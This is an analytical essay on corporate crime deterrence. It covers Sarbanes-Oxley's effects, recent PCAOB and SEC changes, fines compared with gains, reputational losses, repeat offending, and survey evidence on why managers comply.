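Comparing fraud before and after 2002 cannot isolate the act's effect, because much else changed. The Nasdaq share index, which is dominated by technology companies, fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, leaving many executives with worthless share options and less to gain from inflating profits. Andersen closed, and its clients hired new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious. The stock exchanges tightened their own rules on boards, prosecutors made corporate fraud a priority, and the SEC's budget rose. Fraud had also been unusually common, so it would probably have declined even without the act.

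Suppose the share of companies committing fraud fell from 12 percent in 2001 to 8 percent in 2004, and the other changes alone would have reduced it to 9 percent. The act then prevented one percentage point of fraud, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute all four to it. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018) identifies this as an important difficulty for studies of the act generally. Cohen and colleagues' study has this weakness even if their measures of manipulation are right.

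Comparing companies on either side of the $75 million threshold largely avoids the problem, because the scandals and the falling market affected both groups. But that comparison tests only section 404. Certification and the longer prison sentences applied to every listed company at the same time, so there were no similar American companies to compare them with.

The PCAOB's inspections are easier to study because some countries barred its inspectors. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to report weak controls and to warn that a client might fail. Countries that bar inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is still some of the best evidence that a specific part of the act improved audits.

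Chhaochharia and Grinstein, in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, used share prices to examine how investors reacted when the act and the new stock exchange rules were announced. The companies that would have to change most gained value if they were large and lost value if they were small, which suggests that investors expected the rules to help the large ones. But investors were guessing, since nobody yet knew how regulators would apply the rules.

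Coates and Srinivasan concluded that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that research on whether the act caused the improvement was weak. They thought the evidence on its overall costs and benefits was inconclusive. In an SEC survey of 2,901 companies in 2008 and 2009, only 19 percent saw a net benefit from section 404 in the latest completed year, and another 20 percent thought costs and benefits were about equal. Among companies reporting on the year still in progress, 26 percent saw a net benefit.

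### Companies that left the stock market

Critics predicted that the act would drive companies off the stock market. Christian Leuz and colleagues counted 370 companies that "went dark" between 2002 and 2004, or about 123 a year, up from 29 a year from 1998 to 2001. These companies stopped reporting to the SEC while outsiders still owned shares. The researchers linked departures to the dates when the SEC announced or postponed requirements, which makes it more likely that the act was a cause. The companies that left were smaller and had worse accounts than those that stayed. The act may therefore have removed some of the most likely offenders from the market, but their remaining shareholders now knew even less about them.

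Buyers also took more companies private by acquiring all their shares. But half of these companies were worth less than $23 million, so most never had to comply with section 404, and there was a similar trend in Britain without the act. Some owners may have expected the rules to be harsher than they were.

The act is a weaker explanation for the decline in companies joining the market. Small companies' share offerings had already collapsed in 2001, and they did not recover after Congress exempted small companies from the auditor's check. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu (2024) estimated the costs of regulation from how many companies kept their size just below the thresholds at which extra rules apply, and concluded that these costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

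### Would the act pay for itself?

Dyck and colleagues argue that the act would pay for itself if it cut fraud by a tenth. They estimate that fraud costs shareholders $830 billion a year, so a tenth would be worth $83 billion. About 6,000 companies file annual reports of the kind the SEC's 2026 proposal covers. If the act cost each of them $4 million a year, which is surely too high since most are small, the total would be $24 billion, and a 3 percent fall in fraud would cover it. Spreading the loss of reputation over the years a fraud lasts lowers the estimated annual cost of fraud to $650 billion, but the fall needed would still be less than 4 percent.

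The claim is less secure for society as a whole. Much of the $830 billion is value that companies lose when customers and lenders leave after a fraud is exposed. Some of those customers move to honest competitors, and the calculation leaves out what those competitors gain. If only a tenth of the $830 billion were a loss to society, fraud would have to fall by 29 percent to cover the $24 billion in costs. The cost figure also omits any good projects that managers rejected out of excessive caution, for which Coates and Srinivasan found no reliable estimate.

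No one knows whether the act actually cut fraud by a tenth. That would lower the share of large companies committing fraud from about 10 percent to 9, a change too small to detect when the margin of error on Dyck and colleagues' estimate runs from 7 to 14 percent. No event like Andersen's collapse has since allowed anyone to repeat the measurement. In a 2005 survey, 83 percent of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that the act had increased investors' confidence, but only 33 percent agreed that it had reduced fraud.

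### Executives who certified false accounts

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. The first chief executive they charged under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and one of them, Weston Smith, admitted to a false certification. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' suit, which required a lower standard of proof, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

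The case shows why certification adds less than it seems to. To convict under section 906, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was false. If they can prove that, they can usually also prove securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years in prison. Executives can also ask their subordinates to certify the figures first, and later cite those signatures as a reason they believed the figures.

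After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a court-appointed examiner reported that the bank had temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. He thought there was enough evidence for a civil claim that its chief executive had been at least grossly negligent over misleading reports. Nobody at Lehman faced criminal charges, and negligence isn't enough for a conviction under section 906.

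The SEC alleges false certification in many civil cases, where it can seek fines and bans. Section 304 also lets it recover bonuses from a chief executive or finance chief after misconduct leads to a restatement, even if the executive took no part in the misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million under this section. Since 2023 listed companies have also needed policies for recovering executives' excess pay after a restatement, regardless of fault. Such rules give managers a personal reason to prevent false accounts without requiring anyone to prove what the managers knew.

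### Obstruction after Yates and Fischer

When Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, the law punished people who persuaded others to destroy evidence, but did not clearly cover someone who destroyed it alone. The act filled this gap, and its Section 802 also applies before an investigation has begun, if the person destroying records is trying to obstruct one.

Prosecutors then applied the new offences well beyond corporate fraud. John Yates, a fishing captain in the Gulf of Mexico, had undersized grouper thrown overboard after an inspector told him to keep them as evidence. Prosecutors charged him under section 802, which covers any "record, document, or tangible object". In 2015 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The deciding justices limited the section to objects that people use to record or preserve information, although a fish is a tangible object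 in the ordinary sense.

*Fischer v. United States* (2024) concerned another part of the act, which punishes anyone who tampers with records or "otherwise" obstructs an official proceeding. Prosecutors had used it to charge a man who entered the Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. The Court held, by six votes to three, that prosecutors must show that the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, records, objects or other things used in the proceeding.

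Neither decision does much to protect a company that shreds its accounts, because the provisions still plainly cover ledgers and e-mails. *Yates* could matter more in a safety case. A manufacturer that threw away a faulty brake part to obstruct an inspection might escape section 802, although another provision covers destroying objects to keep them out of an official proceeding.

### Cutbacks since 2025

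In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The measure was part of a budget bill, and the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong there. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

The board survives with a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million in 2025. Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to change how it inspects audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported in August that the board would close the office that represents investors.

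The board has also revised rules from 2024 on how audit firms check the quality of their own work. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop several of them, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their systems. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that the SEC approved the amended standard in November and that it takes effect on 15 December. However, the board has also created five teams to strengthen its investigations, according to Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*.

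The SEC's proposal of May 2026, which it had not adopted by early December, would do more to reduce what the act requires of companies. At present most companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares need an auditor's report on their controls, as do many smaller ones with enough revenue. The proposal would require one only from companies that have had at least $2 billion of such shares for two years running and have reported to the SEC for five. That would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60 percent of those now covered. The SEC expects the whole package, which also relaxes many other disclosure requirements, to save companies a net $1.9 billion a year. The companies still subject to the full rules would account for 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares.

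Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that many of the newly exempt companies are not small. The five-year condition would initially exempt GE Vernova, a power-equipment maker with 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly held shares, because it only recently became a separate company. GE Vernova already obtains the auditor's report, so it needs no time to prepare for one. Georgiev would at least keep the current rules for large companies that already comply.

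The SEC argues that the newly exempt companies need the auditor's report less than small ones do, partly because analysts, journalists and large investors watch them more closely. But all three groups were also watching Enron, and their scrutiny did not prevent its fraud.

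## What enforcement records show about penalties and repeat offending

An American court can usually fine a company up to twice its gain from a crime or twice the victims' loss. A company that is fined twice its gain and must also hand over the gain loses three times what it made. By Becker's formula, this penalty deters a company whose chance of being caught is at least one in three, which is about the detection rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for large accounting frauds. The legal maximum is therefore close to what the formula requires for those frauds, but prosecutors seldom seek the maximum, and many other offences are harder to detect.

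### Fines compared with gains

In 2008 the German engineering company Siemens paid American and German authorities $1.6 billion for bribing officials in many countries. The SEC alleged that Siemens had made more than $1.1 billion in profit on the deals. Had Siemens known both figures in advance, the penalty would have deterred the company only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 69 percent.

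The true chance of being caught is probably far lower. The finance professors Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied American bribery cases from 1978 to 2013 and estimated it at about 6 percent. They calculated that penalties would have had to be roughly nine times as large to make the bribes unprofitable on average. That multiple depends on their very uncertain estimate of how many bribes went undiscovered.

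Economists know more about the gains from price-fixing, because they can compare a cartel's prices with prices before it formed or after it ended. John Connor, who has collected hundreds of such estimates, found a median overcharge of 23 percent. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni corrected for weaknesses in the underlying studies and got about 16 percent. American sentencing guidelines are based on an assumed gain of 10 percent of sales, and start the calculation of the fine at 20 percent of sales.

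Suppose a cartel sells $600 million of goods over six years, of which $90 million is overcharge. If it has a 62 percent chance of being caught, as the American estimates imply, a penalty of $145 million would deter it. The guideline fine starts at $120 million. Customers can also sue for three times the overcharge, but Connor and Robert Lande found that they typically recover only 37 percent of the overcharge, or $33 million here. The fine and damages total $153 million, which is just enough to deter the cartel. If the true annual risk is half the estimate, the chance of being caught falls to 37 percent and the penalty needed rises to about $240 million.

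Real penalties seem to be lower than in this example. In 2012 Connor and Lande added up fines, damages and the value of prison sentences for 75 cartels, and concluded that the total was between 9 and 21 percent of what deterrence required. A lower estimate of the overcharge would narrow this gap but not close it. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, federal judges imposed criminal fines on only four organisations for competition offences in the year to September 2025, for a total of $1.2 million. Across all offences, 23 of the 110 organisations sentenced that year received a lower fine because they could not pay the full one.

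### Lost reputation

A company that falsifies its accounts can lose much more from how investors and customers react than from legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that American authorities had pursued for misreporting between 1978 and 2002. For each dollar by which false accounts had inflated a company's market value, the company lost that dollar when the misreporting was revealed, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in lost reputation.

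If a third of frauds come to light, a company that inflates its value by a dollar can expect to lose 12 cents in legal penalties and 90 cents through damage to its reputation. Together these losses roughly cancel the dollar gained. The comparison is loose because people who sell in time gain from the inflated price, while those who still hold the shares bear the loss. Karpoff and his colleagues also counted any fall in the share price they could not otherwise explain as reputational loss, so their figure includes the effect of any other bad news that emerged at the same time.

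A similar method gave a very different result for pollution. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, so the loss from damaged reputation was close to zero.

The likely reason is that the offences harm different people. A bank that has lent money on false accounts will charge more for the next loan, and a supplier may demand cash. People who buy a factory's paint are not harmed when it poisons a river in another state, and most keep buying. A 2017 study of British financial firms by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found the same division within one industry. Firms that had wronged their customers or investors suffered reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine, but those that had harmed third parties suffered no such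 loss.

Foreign bribery is more like pollution in this respect. Karpoff and his colleagues found little loss of reputation in bribery cases unless the authorities also alleged false accounting. Crippa and colleagues report that companies with a bribery case have reputational-risk scores about 28 percent higher than those of similar companies, and that the increase lasts for years. But a higher score need not mean lost business. Deterrence therefore has to come mainly from fines when the victims have no dealings with the company, and a fine large enough to deter false accounting may be much too small to deter the pollution of a river.

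### Meta's estimate of its fines

Outsiders rarely see a company compare an expected fine with revenue. In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents in which staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, compared the two for fraudulent advertising. The articles appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. According to a November 2024 document, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from only the scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, and this sum almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". The same document shows that the company's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation. According to another document, from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take steps that would cost more than 0.15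 percent of revenue, or about $135 million over half a year.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He denied that Meta acted only when forced to, and said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also called an estimate that 10 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods "rough and overly-inclusive". He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

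Revenue also overstates what Meta gained. If it had removed the scam advertisements, other advertisers would have bought much of the space, perhaps at a slightly lower price. If, for example, they had replaced 80 percent of the revenue, Meta's annual gain would have been $1.4 billion instead of $7 billion, which is still more than the largest penalty it expected. No court has yet decided whether Meta broke the law by running these advertisements.

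The documents also suggest that a credible threat worked, since executives planned to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. Similarly, firms in the Bulgarian tax trials responded most to a high chance of an audit within months.

The $1 billion may prove too low. In October 2026, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office) announced the first state suit against Meta over such advertisements. A Californian county had already filed a similar one. Penalties for Meta's other conduct have been rising too. Fortune (2026) compared two orders in a New Mexico child-safety case, which totalled $942 million, with Meta's annual profit of about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in about six days. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly all the other states $18 billion over harm to children.

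On 21 October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The state had asked for $35 to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. The shares rose 2 percent. Meta is appealing, and investors may expect a court to reduce the award. Even the full award would be only 1.4 percent of the company's value, and other news can easily move the shares by more than that in a day.

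### Companies that offend again

More than 40 percent of US enforcement actions for foreign bribery are followed by another against the same firm within ten years, according to Crippa and colleagues. The Swiss engineering group ABB, for example, settled bribery cases in 2004, 2010 and 2022.

A second case against the same company could mean that the first penalty was too weak, or that the company works in an industry where officials constantly ask for bribes. But Crippa and colleagues point out that a second case is also easier for prosecutors to bring. They already have evidence from the first, and the compliance programme the company adopts afterwards often uncovers more. The second case may even concern bribes that the company paid before the first case ended.

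Other offences are also concentrated in a minority of companies. Kluin and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that tracked corporate offending for at least five years. One of the studies covered 567 Dutch companies that handled dangerous substances, and 11 percent of them committed 34 percent of the violations that inspectors found between 2007 and 2021. In a British study of environmental offences, 18 percent of the 2,952 companies committed half the offences.

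Some concentration of offences would occur by chance. The British companies averaged 1.6 offences each. If all of them had offended at least once and were equally likely to offend again, the 528 with the most offences would still have committed about a third of the total. They actually committed half, which suggests that some companies were more prone to offend than others, but by less than the raw figure implies. The Dutch pattern is harder to attribute to chance, since the worst 11 percent had at least 40 violations each.

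Size partly explains why some companies have more violations than others. One American study in the review found that firms with more plants had more violations in total but fewer per plant. A regulator that ranked firms by their number of violations could therefore rank a careful company with 200 plants as a worse offender than a careless company with two.

Regulators also watch known offenders more closely, as they should under Harrington's model. Inspectors who find a serious violation usually return to check that the company has fixed it, and may find another violation. Suppose that half of all companies pay a bribe in a given decade and the authorities catch one in five of those, so 10 percent of companies face a case. After a first case, only 40 percent of the punished companies bribe again, but the authorities now catch three in five of those, so 24 percent face another case. Judged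 by the number of cases, the punished companies look more than twice as corrupt as the rest, even though punishment reduced their bribery by a fifth.

Studies that follow the same firms over time provide limited evidence on whether punishment deters reoffending. In an American study of workplace safety, firms with past violations had more later violations than other firms, but each firm tended to have fewer as the years passed. This is consistent with specific deterrence, although firms that start with an unusually bad record tend to improve anyway. The evidence on sanctions is mixed. Kluin and colleagues cite three studies in which certain laws or kinds of sanction reduced reoffending, and two on environmental offences in which sanctions made little difference. The high rate of repeat cases shows that punishment often fails to stop a company from offending, but not how much worse the company's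 record would have been without punishment.

Focusing on past offenders also misses companies that have not yet offended. Simpson and van Rooij describe a newer British study by Hunter in which companies with clean environmental records differed from offenders on several financial measures. Hunter asks whether regulators could use these measures to step in before a first offence.

### How large cases end

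Many large companies that prosecutors investigate avoid trial and conviction by signing a deferred prosecution agreement or a non-prosecution agreement. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges. The law professor Brandon Garrett, who helps to run a public registry of these cases, counted 306 such agreements between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases, and few of those charged were chief executives. Enron was unusual in that both its chief executives stood trial.

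About a quarter of the earlier agreements in Garrett's data required a monitor, an outsider whom the company pays to check that it reforms. A monitor could in principle detect a relapse that inspectors would miss, but, as with auditors, the company helps choose the monitor and the reports usually stay secret. In May 2025 the Justice Department narrowed the criteria for when it would demand a monitor, and it has ended some existing monitorships early.

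Boeing's case shows that a company may face few consequences for breaking an agreement with prosecutors. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to defer a charge that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had not kept its promise to improve its compliance programme, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The Justice Department then replaced the plea with a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request.

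Prosecutors often cite the collapse of Arthur Andersen to defend agreements that spare companies a conviction. In 2013, Gabriel Markoff tested this argument on 54 listed companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found none that had failed because of the conviction. But prosecutors may have offered agreements to the companies that a conviction would have destroyed, so his result does not show that convicting those companies would be safe.

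The companies that courts sentence are mostly small. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, 66 percent of those sentenced in the year to September 2025 had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7 percent were listed on a stock market. The median fine was $500,000, but the average was $38 million because six fines for money laundering made up more than half the total. Prosecutors also charged an individual in 62 percent of cases, almost twice the share in Garrett's agreements. A small firm's owner often commits the offence himself, which makes him easier to convict than an executive several levels above the offence.

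Only 8 percent of the sentenced organisations had a history of misconduct. Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* puts the share at about 15 percent among large companies that sign agreements. Few of the companies that end up in court seem to benefit from the incentives for good behaviour. Of the 36 organisations to which judges applied the guidelines' formula for fines, one had an effective compliance programme and none had earned credit for reporting its own offence. Companies that report themselves may avoid conviction altogether, so these figures do not show that the incentives fail.

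### American enforcement in 2025 and 2026

*Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) documented that federal penalties for companies were already declining before the second Trump administration. The most recent counts differ in what they include. The table uses the Sentencing Commission's figures, the SEC's totals as reported in Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026), and the law firm Gibson Dunn's tally from its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*.

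| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations sentenced in federal courts (year to September) | 80 | 110 | – |
| SEC enforcement actions (year to September) | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Companies' guilty pleas, agreements and published decisions not to prosecute, Justice Department (calendar year) | 104 | 74 | – |

The rise in sentences is weak evidence about current policy, because sentencing comes at the end of a long process, and most of these investigations began years earlier. Ten years ago the figure was 132. The figure in the third row depends heavily on definitions. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counted only 34 outcomes in 2025, including 21 guilty pleas and three deferred prosecution agreements.

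The decline at the SEC is clearer, especially for large companies. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that actions against listed companies fell by 71 percent in the year to September 2026. That year the agency obtained orders for $1.1 billion, including $343 million in civil penalties. The year before, it announced a record $17.9 billion, but $14.9 billion of that came from one old case over Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme.

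The SEC's explanation, in *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), is that its previous leaders rushed out cases before the presidential inauguration and pursued weak legal theories. It now concentrates on fraud, which can take two years or more to investigate. The explanation has some merit, because since 2022 the agency had brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties over companies' record-keeping, and dropping such cases need not encourage fraud. If the explanation is right, fraud cases should increase by about 2027.

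Counts of fraud cases elsewhere show different trends. Prosecutors brought 51 financial fraud cases in 2025, against a ten-year average of 73, according to Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime* (2026). Wiggins and Palma's *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (2026) reports that white-collar prosecutions of all kinds were the fewest since at least 1986. But the Justice Department's specialist Fraud Section charged 265 people, about as many as in 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Much of that section's work concerns healthcare, which the administration has made a priority.

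The administration has also dropped cases that its predecessors had begun. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reports that Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, counted 162 corporate enforcement actions cancelled and 14 halted in the administration's first year. By this count, at least 18 companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties. Some of the cases may have been weak, and the count does not separate them from strong ones. The SEC disclosed that it had closed 1,095 matters without action in the year to September 2025, but it had never published that figure before, so there is no earlier figure to show whether this one is high.

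Pardons can cancel a penalty even after prosecutors have won the case. In March 2025 Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of defrauding investors. Prosecutors had asked the court to make Milton repay shareholders about $680 million, and the judge had not yet ruled. The same month Trump pardoned the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and the company that ran it. Two months earlier, a court had fined the company $100 million for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. It was apparently the first company to receive a presidential pardon.

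## What managers and inspectors say about why firms comply

Enforcement records show whom the authorities punished, but not what managers were thinking when they obeyed or broke a rule. Researchers have tried to find out by asking, often indirectly, because people like to flatter themselves and their employers.

### Invented offences

In 1996 the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave current and future managers short stories about a manager who commits a corporate crime such as price-fixing, bribery or illegal pollution. They randomly varied details such as how the crime would benefit the firm. Participants said how likely they would be to do the same, how great the risk of punishment was, how wrong the act was and how ashamed they would feel.

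The effect of threats depended on how wrong the reader thought the act was. Readers who strongly objected to it said they would not do it, almost regardless of what they expected to gain or lose. Readers with weaker objections were less willing to do it if they expected legal penalties or other people's disapproval. Regulators seldom know which kind of manager they are dealing with, so this finding does not justify dropping the threat.

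*Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007), a later vignette study, found that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on American managers' willingness to offend. Their willingness was affected by how ethical they judged the act to be and by what they expected to happen if people linked them to the misconduct but no formal penalty followed.

*An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) found more evidence that legal threats deter offending. Its 161 respondents read about a manager who ignored an order from the Environmental Protection Agency or released toxins into a river at well above the permitted level. Respondents admitted at least a 10 percent chance of doing the same in 42 percent of answers about the order and 18 percent of answers about the toxins. Those who expected serious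 legal penalties were less willing to offend, with a correlation of −0.28 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). The correlation was −0.39 for informal consequences, such as losing a job or colleagues' respect after the firm discovered the offence.

However, respondents estimated these risks themselves. Someone who would never poison a river may also imagine harsher consequences for doing so, in which case fear does not explain the restraint. The details that the researchers varied at random are better evidence of cause and effect, but they mattered less. An order from a superior made respondents slightly more willing to offend. Learning that the firm had reprimanded someone for a similar act made them slightly less willing, but learning that it had fired someone made no difference, which suggests that the effect of the reprimand may be chance. Respondents were slightly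 more willing to offend when the imaginary firm had mandatory ethics training. That could also be chance, but it does not support the idea that training helps.

Stated intentions are also a doubtful guide to behaviour, because respondents lose nothing by refusing an imaginary bribe and have no sales target to meet. The sample may be unusual too. Simpson and her colleagues asked 48 manufacturers to take part, but only three agreed, and one of those later withdrew. They recruited their other respondents by post, and about 12 percent of the people they wrote to logged in to the survey.

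Questionnaires may also make managers seem more calculating than they are. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, a study of staff at businesses covered by the Clean Water Act, found that their choices responded equally to the size of a fine and its likelihood. This fits Becker's simplest model, but the questions gave respondents both figures. In the open-ended interviews described in *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, managers generally did not think about deterrence when making ethical choices at work. When they mentioned legal penalties, they were talking about offences such as embezzlement and employee theft, not crimes committed for the company.

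### What managers remember about other firms' penalties

General deterrence works only if companies hear about the punishment of others. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan tested whether they do in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005). They chose eight severe penalties that the EPA had announced in 2000 and telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and areas, asking for the person responsible for environmental compliance.

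Only 42 percent of the managers recognised the case from their own industry, although 89 percent could recall a fine against another company. Most of those who guessed the size of the fine put it at about a tenth of the actual amount. Managers therefore knew that penalties existed but had little of the information they would need to make a calculation like Becker's.

Even so, 63 percent said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. The most common response was to review existing procedures, but about a third reported installing new equipment. Managers were more likely to have acted if they could describe specific cases, but not if they thought detection and a fine more likely. The second finding is hard to explain if fear was the main reason for acting.

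Thornton and colleagues suggest that most of these firms already intended to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check whether they were. A manager who reads that a corroded pipe caused an acid leak at another plant may inspect her own pipes, even if she thinks a fine is no more likely than before.

Penalties also reassure firms that their competitors cannot cheat freely. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 percent of people would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the authorities caught the 5 percent. If he was right, punishing five firms in a hundred helps keep another 75 compliant, and a study that looked only for fear among the 75 would miss this effect. The survey offers some support, since 85 percent of respondents considered the actual penalty reasonable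 and most of the rest thought it too lenient.

The evidence for both explanations is indirect. Respondents reported what their firms had "ever" done but gave only their current view of the risk, so some firms may have acted out of a fear that later faded. Some managers may follow the news and maintain their equipment because they are careful, without either habit causing the other. Respondents also estimated the risk for an imaginary offender, because the researchers could not realistically ask them how likely their own firm was to break the law.

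The same team interviewed managers at 35 chemical and electroplating plants for *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004). They concluded that the most important form of deterrence was "implicit", meaning the overall effect of years of inspections and enforcement. Managers assumed that a serious violation would get them into trouble, much as a driver in an unfamiliar city assumes somebody enforces the speed limit.

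An Australian study is less favourable to deterrence. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, compared how heads of nursing homes perceived the risk of punishment with how well their homes complied. They found little sign that fear of punishment improved compliance. Nor did it work better on owners than on employees, or in for-profit homes than in non-profit ones, as one would expect if money were the main motive.

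### Legal, economic and social pressure on pulp mills

Robert Kagan, Neil Gunningham and Dorothy Thornton visited 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States to see how fear of the law combines with other motives. In a 2003 paper they described each mill as needing three "licences" to operate. Regulators enforce the legal licence. Owners and lenders enforce the economic licence by demanding profits. Neighbours and campaigners enforce the social licence, for example by opposing a mill's expansion after years of bad smells.

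Over three decades, stricter regulation greatly reduced pollution at all the mills and made them more alike. Regulation did not explain the remaining differences, which depended more on local pressure and managers' commitment to the environment. The need for profit limited how far any mill would go beyond the law.

Fourteen mills are too few to separate these causes precisely, and local protest can itself persuade regulators to act. Large mills are also unusually exposed to public pressure because they stay in one place and everyone nearby can smell them. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), by the same researchers, examines trucking, where many small firms compete fiercely on price and few people know whose lorry produced the smoke. Social pressure had much less effect there, which suggests that regulators cannot rely on it when the public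 cannot tell which company is responsible.

### Persuasion first

Inspectors have often preferred persuasion to punishment. In the early 1980s Keith Hawkins followed British water-pollution officers at work and found that they spent most of their time negotiating improvements. They usually reserved prosecution for firms they considered deliberate or defiant offenders. They needed the firms' cooperation to learn what was going into the rivers, and thought a quick prosecution would end that cooperation.

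Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned this habit into a strategy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the bottom, where most cases should end, an inspector explains the problem and asks the firm to fix it. If the firm refuses, the regulator moves up to a formal warning, then to fines, prosecution and finally the loss of its licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

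The intermediate steps make the threat believable. A regulator that can only write letters or close a factory will probably never close one over a leaking valve, and the owner knows it. If a regulator can impose a small fine next month and a larger one the month after, the owner has a reason to fix the valve now. Starting gently also avoids antagonising firms that would have complied anyway.

The psychologist Tom Tyler gives another reason for starting gently. He argues that people obey authorities they consider legitimate even when nobody is watching, and that legitimacy depends more on fair procedure than on a favourable result. Fair procedure includes letting people give their side, treating similar cases alike and correcting mistakes. In Milwaukee, for example, men arrested for domestic violence were less likely to reoffend if they felt the police had treated them fairly.

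In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues tested Tyler's theory by giving business professionals vignettes about pollution. Fairness and legitimacy mattered only among managers who dealt directly with regulators. This fits the theory, since a manager who has never met an inspector has little personal experience of fair or unfair treatment. A regulator that cuts its visits may therefore lose goodwill as well as information. But the study again measured only what managers said they would do, and managers who meet regulators may differ from those who don't in other ways.

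Tests of responsive regulation have given mixed results. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker studied Australian firms that had dealt with the competition regulator. In 2009 they reported some evidence that firms behaved better when the regulator matched its toughness to their cooperation, though their attitudes did not improve. Respectful treatment improved firms' attitudes but not their behaviour.

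Persuasion also fails with a determined offender. One of the eight cases in Thornton and colleagues' survey was an electroplating company in Denver that kept discharging toxic metals into the sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that the regulator should have escalated much earlier. Their approach has more trouble with an offender that appears to cooperate, as Volkswagen did before it admitted cheating. A regulator that judges firms by their attitude also needs an independent way to check what they do.

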